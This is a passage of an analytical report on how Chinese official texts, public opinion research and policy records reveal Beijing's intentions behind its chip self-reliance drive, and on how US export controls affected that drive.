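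Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that a vivid display of public anger, even without street protests, draws foreigners' attention to a threat. He adds that by visibly managing the anger, the state assures them that it will hold back if they comply. Chubb's example is the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, where a wave of online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of the shoal.

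### Experiments in China

Survey experiments like the ones Quek ran with Americans can also test whether Chinese citizens mind when their government fails to carry out a threat.

Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, ran such experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. In the first two surveys, 3,261 people read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, China stayed out. In the others, China made a threat and backed down after a verbal warning, a show of force, or the use of force with or without Chinese casualties.

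Compared with staying out, even an empty verbal threat raised disapproval of the government by 5.6 percentage points in the first survey, 14 points in the second and 12 points overall. The first result is weak evidence on its own, because only about 200 people read each version and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The second survey was about twice as large, and its result is much harder to attribute to chance.

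Li and Chen's third survey concerned a promise to take part in a UN peacekeeping operation. Respondents again disapproved when the government broke it, mainly because they worried about China's international reputation. Many said they would express their disapproval through social media, government offices or the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the general population. This difference may matter less than usual, since the government probably pays particular attention to people who complain online.

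The wording of an unfulfilled threat strongly affects how the public reacts to it. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and the other reminding people of selected recent events. People disapproved more when the government explicitly threatened to use force and then did nothing. But vague threats with no action behind them, which Weiss and Dafoe call "bluster", increased approval. In her testimony, Weiss gave the example of the air defence zone China declared over the East China Sea in 2013.

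Two other messages increased approval. One justified present restraint by pointing to future success, and the other stressed a shared history of injustice by foreign powers. Speeches on self-reliance often combine the two, telling the public that foreigners have tried to hold China back and that patient work will make it strong. If this message works as well for technology as it does for island disputes, a Chinese leader would have good reason to use it whatever the purpose of the chip programme.

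Leaders can also make a retreat more acceptable. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment that presented people in China with a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The results suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure for war by threatening economic sanctions instead, accepting UN mediation, appealing to China's peaceful identity or emphasising the economic costs of fighting. American military threats, however, might make the public more hostile and a retreat harder. Quek and Johnston note that Chinese leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis, whereas a leader who relied on audience costs would want less.

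### The sceptics

Disapproval in a survey does not show that leaders suffer politically in a real crisis. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the war between China and India, and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. According to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*, a 2012 study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg found no evidence of them in a dozen crises between great powers.

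Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders rarely make threats that leave them no way out. Leaders usually leave the time, place and nature of their response unclear, and can later say that the threat did not cover what the other side did, or that they will respond in some other way. Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed a tough policy punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

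Supporters of the theory can reply that such cases should be rare. If leaders know they would be punished for breaking an explicit threat, they will avoid making one unless they mean it, and historians will seldom see the punishment. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning some people to read about a broken threat. But the researchers tell those people plainly that the government made a threat and backed down, while a real government would try to obscure both facts.

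Both sides may be largely right. Chinese citizens dislike it when their government fails to carry out a clear threat, and governments avoid that disapproval by being vague. Weiss and Dafoe's finding about bluster supports Snyder and Borghard, because it suggests that vagueness is popular as well as safe. An outsider should therefore give more weight to a specific public commitment than to a merely forceful one.

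### A promise without a deadline

Most of this research concerns military crises, in which a leader threatens to respond if another country takes a particular action. A promise of self-reliance usually has no deadline, and it is unclear what would count as breaking it. China's leaders can claim success if the country makes slightly more of its own chips each year, and if it makes fewer, they can blame foreign restrictions and call for greater effort.

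The 70 percent target for domestic chips was an exception because it had a number and a date. China missed it and Xi remained in power, which suggests that the public either did not care much about the target or could not punish him for missing it.

People also have less reason to object to a missed chip target than to an empty threat. Respondents in Li and Chen's experiments worried that a broken commitment would damage China's reputation abroad. Foreigners who learn that China is still buying their chips may doubt its technical ability, but the purchases do not show that it would bluff about war. Most citizens would also never know whose chips a data centre was using.

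Research on economic disputes offers a more relevant, though still imperfect, comparison. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021) found in survey experiments about the trade war that approval of the Chinese government depended on both its reputation for resolve and the economic consequences. A leader who quietly let companies import better chips might therefore lose little support, especially if the economy benefited.

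A public concession to Washington could do Xi more political harm. If he agreed to end subsidies for domestic chips in return for looser export controls, the public could see what he had given up and who had asked for it. Many might object, since only 4 percent of people in the poll wanted to negotiate over the controls. Snyder and Borghard would attribute these objections to the public's hawkish views rather than to audience costs, because people would dislike the deal even if Xi had never promised self-reliance. A foreign negotiator would have to take the objections into account whatever their cause.

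Companies and local officials may be better placed than the public to hold the leadership to its promises. They know which chips state companies are buying, and some have staked money or careers on the policy. Investors can refuse to build the next factory, and a province can hold back its own money. Analysts could therefore learn more about how firmly Beijing has committed itself from what it has promised these groups, such as a fixed subsidy or a guaranteed order, than from counting references to self-reliance in speeches.

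## How do analysts read Chinese official texts, and how reliable are their methods?

Foreign analysts seldom see the contracts and internal orders that bind Beijing to companies and provinces. They work mostly from published speeches, documents and newspaper articles. Much of this material repeats the same phrases year after year, so analysts try to establish who issued a text and whether anything in it is new.

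### Who is speaking

Analysts usually give more weight to statements from higher-ranking people and bodies in the Party or government. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sets out a ranking that draws on the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Swaine, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy. Speeches by top leaders are among the most authoritative sources. Formal documents from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council also rank near the top, because ministries and provinces have to act on them. A ministry's spokesperson also gives the government's official position, but usually on a narrow question and often in stock phrases.

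Editorials in the People's Daily are highly authoritative because the newspaper represents the Central Committee. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) cites a former editor's account that the most important ones need the Party general secretary's approval. Commentaries signed "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of China", are less authoritative. Swaine thinks the paper's international department writes them, and later described them as, at best, a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. Some seem to be written for foreign readers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that Zhong Sheng articles against American tariffs quote American critics of the tariffs.

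An article under a scholar's own name carries still less authority, even in an important publication. Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, prints both Xi's speeches and essays by academics, so an analyst has to check the author as well as the journal.

The Global Times ranks near the bottom in authority. It belongs to the People's Daily, but it is a commercial newspaper and does not speak for its parent. Journalists often quote it because it reacts quickly and colourfully. After President-elect Donald Trump spoke to Taiwan's president by phone in December 2016, a Guardian headline used a Global Times editorial to report that, according to state media, China "should plan to take Taiwan by force".

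Low-ranking sources are still useful. Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that they indicate what domestic pressure the government is allowing and how far public debate may go. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* adds that the authorities have used the Global Times to send deliberately vague signals. Beijing risks little by issuing a warning in such a paper because it can easily disown it.

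A speech by Xi is better evidence of what the leadership wants people to hear than a newspaper column is, but it may not commit the leadership to act.

### Summaries of closed meetings

The text that specialists interpreted so differently in April 2025 was a readout, the official summary of a closed meeting, in this case a Politburo study session. At these sessions, an expert usually lectures on a subject that matters to the general secretary, who then gives his own views. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, one lecturer said preparation took over three months, and there can be three dress rehearsals.

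These sessions usually spread views the leader already holds, but action sometimes follows. ChinaTalk points to a July 2023 session on military governance that preceded the purge of nine generals that December. Officials may also quote a session in later policies, as the industry ministry did in 2021 with Xi's 2019 remarks on blockchain.

Xinhua's readout of the 2025 session condenses Xi's remarks and includes almost nothing about the lecture or the discussion. It is therefore good evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to know, but it offers little evidence of what Politburo members disagreed about.

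### Fixed formulas

Party writers express policy in set phrases called *tifa*, such as *zili ziqiang*. When every official has to use a phrase, an analyst learns little about any one official from its use. A new, altered or missing phrase is more informative, because someone probably decided to depart from the usual wording.

Chan and Zhong give an example from the end of the Mao era. In February 1977, a few months after Mao's death, the People's Daily pledged to uphold whatever decisions he had made. In May 1978 it published an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth, which implied that Mao's word was no longer final. Chan and Zhong say the new slogan effectively foretold Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms, which began late that year. But while a careful reader in May 1978 could have worked out that Mao's loyalists were losing ground, it would have been much harder to guess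 what economic policy would follow.

Wording can also change because the Party has updated its vocabulary. The Party adopted the phrase "self-reliance and self-strengthening" for science and technology only in October 2020, so its presence in the headline of the 2025 readout on AI and its absence from the readout of an earlier session in 2018 is less significant than it may seem.

### Two Politburo sessions on AI

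The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018 and its second on 25 April 2025. Xinhua summarised both, and the two summaries are easier to compare than a speech and a newspaper article would be. The table uses DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) for the first and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* for the second.

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 | Purposes the change favours |
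|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | No mention, but China should hold core AI technologies "in our own hands" | High-end chips and basic software are named targets | Insurance; preparation for conflict |
| **Gaps** | A brief instruction to attend to shortcomings | Praise for a "leap" in China's strength, then an admission of weakness in basic theory and core technologies | Insurance; industrial development |
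| **Application** | Detailed aims for industry, medicine, education, elder care and public security | Fewer details, mostly about industry, but a place in the headline | Industrial development |
| **Risk** | Two sentences on safety, law and ethics | A paragraph on "unprecedented" risks, with monitoring and early warning | None clearly |
| **Cooperation** | No mention | A closing paragraph on helping poorer countries and agreeing global rules | Industrial development; dominance |

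The wish to control core AI technology predates the American restrictions on AI chips, which came four years after the first session. By 2025 Xi was naming the products that China had most trouble replacing. With foreign supplies partly cut off, this change is consistent with seeking insurance or preparing for conflict. But a government seeking dominance would need the same chips, so the change is only weak evidence against dominance as the goal.

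Both readouts are competitive in tone. In 2018 Xi wanted China to gain "the initiative in global science and technology competition" and to occupy the high ground in core technologies. A reader of only the 2025 text might mistake its ambition for something new.

The admission of weakness makes it slightly less likely that bargaining was the main purpose, since a bluffing government has reason to exaggerate its progress. But foreigners already knew China was struggling to make advanced chips, so the admission revealed little. Xi may simply have wanted officials to work harder.

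Analysts could reach opposite conclusions about whether Xi's interest in application grew between 2018 and 2025, depending on whether they compared headlines or counted sentences. ChinaTalk emphasises that application had become much more prominent by 2025, when it appeared beside self-reliance in the headline. Yet the 2018 readout has more text about application and mentions several public services that the later one omits. The headline is probably the better guide, because it shows officials what to put first.

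Only part of the paragraph on risk appears to be new. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote that China's leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They also found warning and emergency systems similar to those in the paragraph in ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan from February 2025. In any case, a government could worry about dangerous AI whatever its reason for wanting domestic chips.

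The offer of cooperation may have been a response to the United States. In his newsletter Sinocism, Bill Bishop likened it to a response to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing. ChinaTalk suspects that China wanted common rules partly so that Chinese AI could spread abroad more easily. That spread would bring in export earnings and could make other countries dependent on China.

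The changes slightly favour insurance and industrial development and leave the case for dominance roughly unchanged. An analyst should not multiply the likelihood ratios for all five as if they were independent, because American export controls alone could explain why Xi named chips, dwelt on gaps and appealed to third countries.

### When the translation changes the evidence

In April 2025, Xi described what China must do to *yingde youshi* in AI. CSIS translates the phrase as "gain an advantage", and the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "secure a competitive edge". But the CSET translation of the Xinhua readout uses "win superiority", and its introduction says that Xi stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI.

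*Youshi* can mean either "advantage" or "superiority". The CSET translator chose "advantages" in the first paragraph of the readout, where Xi praises China's system for mobilising national resources. Using "superiority" in the later passage is defensible, but it makes the English sentence suggest a desire for dominance more strongly than the Chinese does.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government seeks dominance and a 70 percent chance that it seeks insurance. If a phrase is translated as "win superiority," and the analyst judges that wording twice as likely from a government seeking dominance as from one seeking insurance, the estimate for dominance rises to 46 percent. If the same phrase is translated as "gain an advantage," and the analyst judges that wording only 1.1 times as likely, the estimate rises to 32 percent, so the translator's choice makes a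 difference of 14 percentage points.

The CSET version also lacks the sentence about weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, which is in both the Chinese text and the official English version. Without it, the passage goes straight from China's progress to an unexplained call to face "disparities", so Xi would seem more confident to a reader who relied on this version.

Official translations can also mislead. Xinhua's English version of Xi's remarks calls AI a "global public good", and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in DigiChina's forum that Xi had borrowed this language from international statements on AI safety. ChinaTalk points out that the Chinese word is "international", not "global", and that Xi was talking about the benefits of AI rather than protection from its dangers. Chinese officials had for years used "international public good" to promote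 the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Xi had adopted foreign ideas about safety.

English readers may see a change where there was none. DigiChina translated one phrase in the 2018 readout as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while the 2025 translations use "safe" or "safety". The Chinese texts used the same word each time, *anquan*, which can mean either "secure" or "safe".

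### The Policy Change Index

Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong tried to detect changes in the Party's priorities while relying less on human judgement. They assumed that the Party uses the People's Daily to prepare people for new policies, so the front page changes before the policy does. They used 1.9 million articles published between 1946 and March 2019, about 12 percent of them from the front page.

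For each quarter, Chan and Zhong trained a neural network on articles from the previous five years to predict whether an article had appeared on the front page, using its text and a few other details, such as its length. They then tested the network on other articles from those five years and on articles from the quarter itself. If the editors' priorities had stayed the same, it should have done about equally well on both.

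A simple count of correct guesses would be a poor test. A model that never chose the front page would be right about 88 percent of the time. Chan and Zhong used a measure called the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's front-page guesses that are correct) with recall (the share of front-page articles that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Policy Change Index is the absolute difference between the two F1 scores. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.8 for the five-year period, which gives an F1 of 0.8. In the next quarter, the editors start putting articles about rural poverty on the front page. The model misses many of them, and its recall falls to 0.5 and its precision to 0.7. F1 is now about 0.58, and the index is 0.22.

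The index also rises when the model predicts the front page unexpectedly well. In the years before 1993, reformers and conservatives disagreed about the economy, and the front page was hard to predict. Early in 1993, pro-market articles began to appear there more consistently, and the model's predictions improved.

Chan and Zhong found that the index jumped before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the reforms of 1978 and their acceleration in 1993. It also jumped in 2004, five quarters before a slowdown in reform. But it did not jump before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966 or before the 4 trillion yuan stimulus of 2008, and it did not register the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests at all. Chan and Zhong explain that Mao began the Cultural Revolution as a covert operation, that the stimulus was a reaction to a sudden crisis, and that the Party did not want to discuss Tiananmen.

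The successes are less impressive than real forecasts would be. Chan and Zhong built the index after the events and settled on a five-year period after trying others. They also used articles from as late as 2017 to represent word meanings, so even the models for the 1960s contained some later information. The index also cannot show what a new policy will be, so the researchers had to read a sample of articles and sort them by topic to interpret the jump in 1993.

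The failures matter more for judging strategic intent. A drive to make chips at home is the kind of policy the index might detect early, because Beijing needs officials and companies to know about it. If the government also planned to cut other countries off from technology, it would have good reason to keep that out of the newspaper.

Some later predictions are better tests because they were made in advance. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves*, from the Mercatus Center, reports that in spring 2019, two weeks before trade talks broke down, the index suggested China would not make substantial concessions to the United States. In 2020 it detected an unusual emphasis on military power, a few months before Chinese jets crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. But Zhong worked at the Mercatus Center, and two successes chosen by the index's supporters do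 not show how often it is right.

Chan and Zhong (2020), in *The “Value” of Propaganda*, applied a similar method to the Hong Kong protests of 2019. Shortly before the 1989 crackdown, the People's Daily stopped calling the Tiananmen demonstrators "protesters" and began calling them "rioters". Chan and Zhong trained a model to guess the date of a 1989 article from its wording, then gave it articles about Hong Kong. On 5 August 2019 the coverage resembled that of 26 May 1989, nine days before the crackdown.

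No military assault like the one in 1989 followed, but Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong the next year. The model correctly detected a harsher tone, but it was trained on only one crackdown, so it could not show how often such a tone leads to violence.

### Wartime predictions and captured records

Analysts can rarely check whether they read a foreign government's propaganda correctly, because its internal records stay closed. Germany's defeat in 1945 gave researchers a chance to do so. During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission had studied German broadcasts and newspapers for clues to Nazi leaders' plans. Alexander George of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, later compared their conclusions with German documents. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) examines how the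 analysts tried to predict German initiatives, and *Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1959) is the full study.

The CIA's review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George* describes 20 case studies in which George reconstructed the analysts' reasoning. He also calculated the percentage of inferences that were correct, counting only those that the records could confirm or refute. That percentage depends on how hard the questions were. An analyst who predicts every week that nothing will change will usually be right but will miss the one event that matters. George cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis could be an objective tool for making certain kinds of inference, and that analysts could improve its techniques.

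In one case, British analysts did better than the Americans. German propaganda was promising retaliation against Britain, and the British analysts reasoned that Nazi leaders would not deceive their own people about something so important. They correctly concluded that Germany had some kind of new weapon. These were the V-weapons, which included flying bombs and rockets. The analysts also estimated that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would start promising retaliation no more than about three months before Germany could deliver it.

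This reasoning assumed that Goebbels would face consequences if he disappointed the public. Most Chinese statements about self-reliance set no deadline, so analysts can infer less from them.

The Americans also did worse over North Africa, which the Allies invaded in November 1942. Nobody had told them to look for signs that Germany feared an attack there, so they kept looking for signs that it expected one across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Someone who searches Chinese speeches only for evidence of a race for supremacy could make a similar mistake. George also recognised that, to preserve surprise, a government might not prepare its public for a major action at all.

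Wartime analysts disagreed about whether to count words or interpret them. The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* recounts that Harold Graves, who organised the American monitoring service, did not know how to analyse foreign propaganda until someone suggested classifying and counting it. His analysts soon began to recognise patterns without counting. The review of George's book recommends combining the two approaches to suit each problem and finds considerable value in comparing what a government tells different audiences.

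### Selective quotation, word counts and secret texts

A long official text contains quotations to support almost any interpretation. One analyst could accurately quote Xi in the 2025 readout on gaining an advantage, and another could accurately quote him on benefiting humanity. Bishop called the passage on chips bad news for Nvidia and took the session as further evidence that China and the United States had passed "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems. The passage shows that Beijing wanted Chinese chips, but it cannot show what Beijing would do if Washington withdrew its controls. Analysts can reduce the problem of selective quotation by choosing which subjects to compare before they start reading and by reporting passages that don't fit their conclusion.

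Counting words avoids this kind of selection but can mislead when the newspaper itself changes. Suppose a newspaper mentions self-reliance in 200 of its 10,000 articles one year and in 300 of 20,000 the next. The number of articles mentioning it has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Such changes in a newspaper can be large. In Chan and Zhong's data, 52 percent of People's Daily articles were on the front page in one quarter of 1946, compared with 5.8 percent in one quarter of 2010.

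A raw count can also mix different meanings. In the 2025 readout, "controllable" describes hardware and software that do not depend on foreigners, and also AI that does not cause harm. Counting the word would combine a policy on suppliers with a policy on safety.

Even an accurately measured trend may have an unexpected cause. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied over a million People's Daily articles from 1993 to 2022 and found that as a leader consolidates power in a second term, foreign coverage falls and the leader's own remarks on foreign affairs replace it. More articles about Xi's views on foreign technology could therefore reflect his control of the newspaper as well as a change in policy.

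The texts that would reveal most about intentions may be secret. Outsiders sometimes see such texts when instructions to the media leak. The China Project describes one instruction, reportedly from January 2017, that told news organisations to use only Xinhua's articles on relations with the United States. But outsiders struggle to confirm that leaked documents are genuine.

The Party also decides when to release a speech. In April 2020, Xi spoke to the economic commission about tightening the world's dependence on Chinese industry, but Qiushi did not publish the speech until that autumn. Before then, an outsider could have read everything the Party published and not known that he had made the argument.

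## Did China's policies follow its words, and did either follow the export controls?

Outsiders can't read what the Party keeps secret, but they can compare its published texts with what the government did next, and for chips this record goes back twenty years. Beijing usually backed its words with money and orders, although it missed its best-known target. In one well-documented case, it stopped mentioning a policy in public but continued it. The drive for self-reliance began well before the American controls that some analysts blame for it, so the remaining dispute is about how much the controls added to it.

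### The record since 2006

Most of this table's entries on foreign controls come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a reference work for members of the US Congress.

| Period | Words | Chinese policy | Foreign controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2006** | Leaders promote "indigenous innovation" | A 15-year science plan aims to cut dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent | American companies can sell China a wide range of chip technology |
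| **2014–15** | Beijing announces Made in China 2025 | The first chip fund opens; China aims to make 70 percent of its chips by 2025 | No major change |
| **2018** | Made in China 2025 vanishes from official media | Work on the plan continues | Washington cuts off ZTE, then relents |
| **2019–20** | The Party adopts "self-reliance and self-strengthening" for technology | The second chip fund opens; government offices start replacing foreign computers | Washington blacklists Huawei, then restricts chips that foreign plants make for it |
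| **2021–22** | A new five-year plan names chip tools and materials | State companies receive orders to replace foreign software | Washington restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 |
| **2023–24** | Xi promotes "new quality productive forces" | The third chip fund opens; telecoms operators receive orders to remove foreign chips | Washington widens its controls; Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking machines |
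| **2025–26** | The Party promises "extraordinary measures" in its next five-year plan | New chip plants must buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers | Washington loosens some controls and tightens others |

In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had violated American sanctions on Iran. President Trump promised ZTE a reprieve the following month. In 2019 the government put Huawei, another Chinese telecoms equipment maker, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that can receive certain goods only if the seller has a licence. A year later it extended the licence requirement to chips that factories anywhere in the world made for Huawei using American technology.

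These two cases affect what counts as "before the controls". A 2021 policy came before the general restrictions on AI chips, but after Chinese leaders had seen the US government cut off two of China's best-known companies.

The United States also tightened the October 2022 restrictions over time. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and Washington restricted those too in 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly, and put another 140 organisations on the Entity List.

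### Money, orders and targets

Beijing invests in chips mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund. It started with about 139 billion yuan in 2014. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion, or about $47 billion. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion for all public funding of China's chip industry since 2014, nearly three times the $52.7 billion that the United States authorised for its own in 2022.

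The first fund opened six years before the Party adopted "self-reliance and self-strengthening" as its phrase for technology policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's stated goal in 2014 was already to have a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Dating the policy from the slogan would therefore put its start much too late.

Most of the orders to buy Chinese products came later. In 2019 the Party leadership reportedly told government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. Document 79, a directive of September 2022, reportedly gave state companies until 2027 to replace foreign software. In 2024, according to CSIS, the industry ministry told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

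Some companies obey such orders more than others. Ding reported in 2023 that Inspur, China's leading server supplier, sold to 56 percent of the state companies that Beijing controls directly but to only 31 percent of China's 500 largest companies. Chinese products had less than a quarter of the market for advanced business-management and engineering-design software. Software is harder to replace than hardware because employees get used to particular programs.

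Beijing has kept to the same course in its five-year plan for 2026–30. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software. Some provinces have set technical targets. In January 2026, Zhejiang said it would design and make chips in the 7-to-3-nanometre generations within five years. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and CSIS says the export controls have largely kept China from advancing beyond 7 nanometres.

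China fell far short of its target for making its own chips, but its toolmakers supplied 35 percent of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment, beating a target of 30 percent. Beijing's promises therefore indicated fairly well where it would spend money, but they were a poor guide to the results.

### How Made in China 2025 disappeared

Made in China 2025 was a plan to turn Chinese companies into leaders in ten industries, including robotics and information technology. Beijing launched it in May 2015 and publicised it heavily. Chen, in *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, traced the name through nearly 3,000 articles from Xinhua, the People's Daily and five American news organisations. The two Chinese outlets mentioned the plan in more than 1,400 articles between 2015 and 2017, compared with 17 from the American outlets between 2014 and 2017.

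American interest in Made in China 2025 grew after MERICS, a think tank in Berlin, published a long study of the plan in December 2016. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative mentioned the plan 116 times in a report on unfair Chinese trade practices. The Trump administration announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods in April, and trade talks ended without a deal in early May. On 17 May, Chinese official media nearly stopped using the plan's name, and only about 40 articles mentioned it over the following year.

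The silence was at least partly ordered, since a leaked directive from June 2018 repeated an instruction to the media not to report on the plan. Asia Times dates the silence slightly later, citing a count in which Xinhua mentioned the plan more than 140 times in the first half of 2018 but stopped after 5 June. On either date, the silence followed American pressure. The earlier date falls in the same week that Trump promised to help ZTE, and Chen suggests that Beijing may have stopped the coverage in return, though the timing could be a coincidence.

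The name "Made in China 2025" also disappeared from more authoritative texts. In March 2019, Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report to the legislature for the first time in three years (Meng 2019, *Beijing vows to upgrade country's manufacturing in 'two sessions' conference*). The planning agency omitted it from its report too, according to the Macau Daily Times, although both reports had featured it prominently a year earlier. *Evolving Made in China 2025* (Zenglein and Holzmann) found that officials had also largely dropped the phrase "self sufficiency rate", because foreigners took it as a sign that China meant to replace their products.

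China kept working on the plan during the silence. According to PBS's *Made in China 2025*, Trump cited the silence as evidence that China had abandoned the plan. The 2019 budget raised spending on science and technology by 13.4 percent, to 354 billion yuan, and the second chip fund opened later that year. Zenglein and Holzmann counted 445 official documents on carrying out the plan by the end of 2018. They also found almost 4,000 pilot projects, about 90 percent of which the authorities had announced in the previous two years. Some of these projects came before the silence, so the budget and the new fund are stronger evidence that the policy survived it.

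Chen found that official media also kept using related phrases. "Indigenous innovation" appeared about as often after May 2018 as before, and "core technology" appeared somewhat more often. Both phrases became much more common in the second quarter of 2019, when trade talks broke down and Washington blacklisted Huawei. Five of the 40 or so articles that still named Made in China 2025 were about relations with Europe, where Beijing may have thought the name would cause less trouble. Chen calls the episode a "concession in perception".

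Some people in Beijing doubted the plan. Asia Society's *The Story So Far* recounts that Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, publicly called it "a waste of money". But in the report where he avoided the plan's name, Li still promised to make China "a major manufacturing power".

A missing phrase is less informative when leaders have a reason to keep quiet, and Washington had given Beijing one. Suppose an analyst in 2018 thought there was a 20 percent chance that Beijing would abandon the plan. Suppose also that there was a 90 percent chance Beijing would stop using the plan's name if it was giving up, and a 70 percent chance if it meant to carry on quietly. The name's disappearance should then have raised the analyst's estimate only to about 24 percent. Carrying on quietly is not evidence of an aggressive purpose either, because a government that only wanted better industries would also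 drop a name that was attracting tariffs.

### Did the controls start the drive?

People who argue about the effect of export controls often have different effects in mind. The controls might have started China's drive for technological self-reliance, made the government pursue it harder, or persuaded reluctant companies to take part.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that China's drive for self-reliance came before them. Its evidence includes the 2014 chip fund, Made in China 2025 and two five-year plans. The earlier plan, for 2016–20, calls on China to "cultivate integrated circuit industrial systems", which might mean only that China wanted a bigger chip industry. The later plan dates from 2021, after the restrictions on Huawei, so it can't show what China wanted before them.

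Even so, FDD is right that American chip controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China's 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips and set up large state projects to pursue it. Older foreign embargoes and sanctions may have contributed to the drive.

China's policies also helped bring about the export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington tightened the controls partly because it worried about China's plans for a self-sufficient chip industry and about the military use of civilian technology. The controls later gave Beijing another reason to continue its policies.

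### Did the controls speed it up?

CSIS argues that the export controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip, it reached 40 percent.

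FDD replies that the controls make Beijing's plans much harder to carry out, because China can't reliably make the best lithography machines, memory or design software. These positions are compatible if "accelerated" refers to effort. For example, if China needs 100 units of progress to become self-reliant and makes 10 a year, it will take 10 years. The controls might lead Beijing to double its spending but also deny it the best tools, cutting what each yuan achieves by 60 percent. China would then make 8 units of progress a year and need 12.5 years.

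State support for China's chip industry was already growing before the general export controls of October 2022. CSIS reports that Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The second chip fund was 47 percent larger than the first. Another 47 percent increase would have made the third fund about 300 billion yuan, so the controls would account for only 44 billion of its 140 billion yuan increase over the second. This may underestimate the effect of foreign pressure, since the second fund came after the ZTE and Huawei cases and was perhaps partly a response to them.

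In August 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that it had blocked that April, and in January 2026 it approved a better one. If American controls alone had sustained China's drive for self-reliance, these concessions should have weakened it, but Beijing restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips and told companies to buy half of the equipment for new plants from domestic suppliers. Beijing evidently wanted more than access to the chips on offer, though distrust of Washington could explain that.

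### Did the controls win companies over?

The controls probably had their greatest effect on companies. For decades, Beijing urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies mostly preferred foreign ones, which were better. That preference held back Chinese suppliers, which needed demanding customers to improve. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls brought into line people and companies in China that were "previously not as fully committed" to reducing their use of American technology.

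A company can come to prefer Chinese chips without becoming more patriotic. Suppose it gets a value of 100 a year from foreign chips and 80 from Chinese ones, but only 40 if its foreign supply stops before it has prepared an alternative. It will prefer Chinese chips once it thinks the chance of a cut-off is more than one in three. A speech by Xi does little to change that estimate, but seeing Washington cut off Huawei might change it a lot.

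Castro (2026) makes a similar argument about software in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, pointing out that developers who once preferred American chips now design for Chinese ones. This shift could last, because engineers who have rewritten their programs for a Huawei chip have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the controls end.

Many companies also appear to remain unconvinced. The government would not need to require new plants to buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers if the plants' owners already wanted to. CSIS found that Chinese chipmakers were designing American tools out of their production lines, yet many American toolmakers were still selling more to China each year because China's chip industry was growing so fast. Chinese internet companies were also reportedly trying to order millions of Nvidia chips in autumn 2026.

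### What before-and-after comparisons miss

Much of the evidence about the export controls comes from comparing China before and after them. Such comparisons can show that something changed, but not how China would have developed without the controls.

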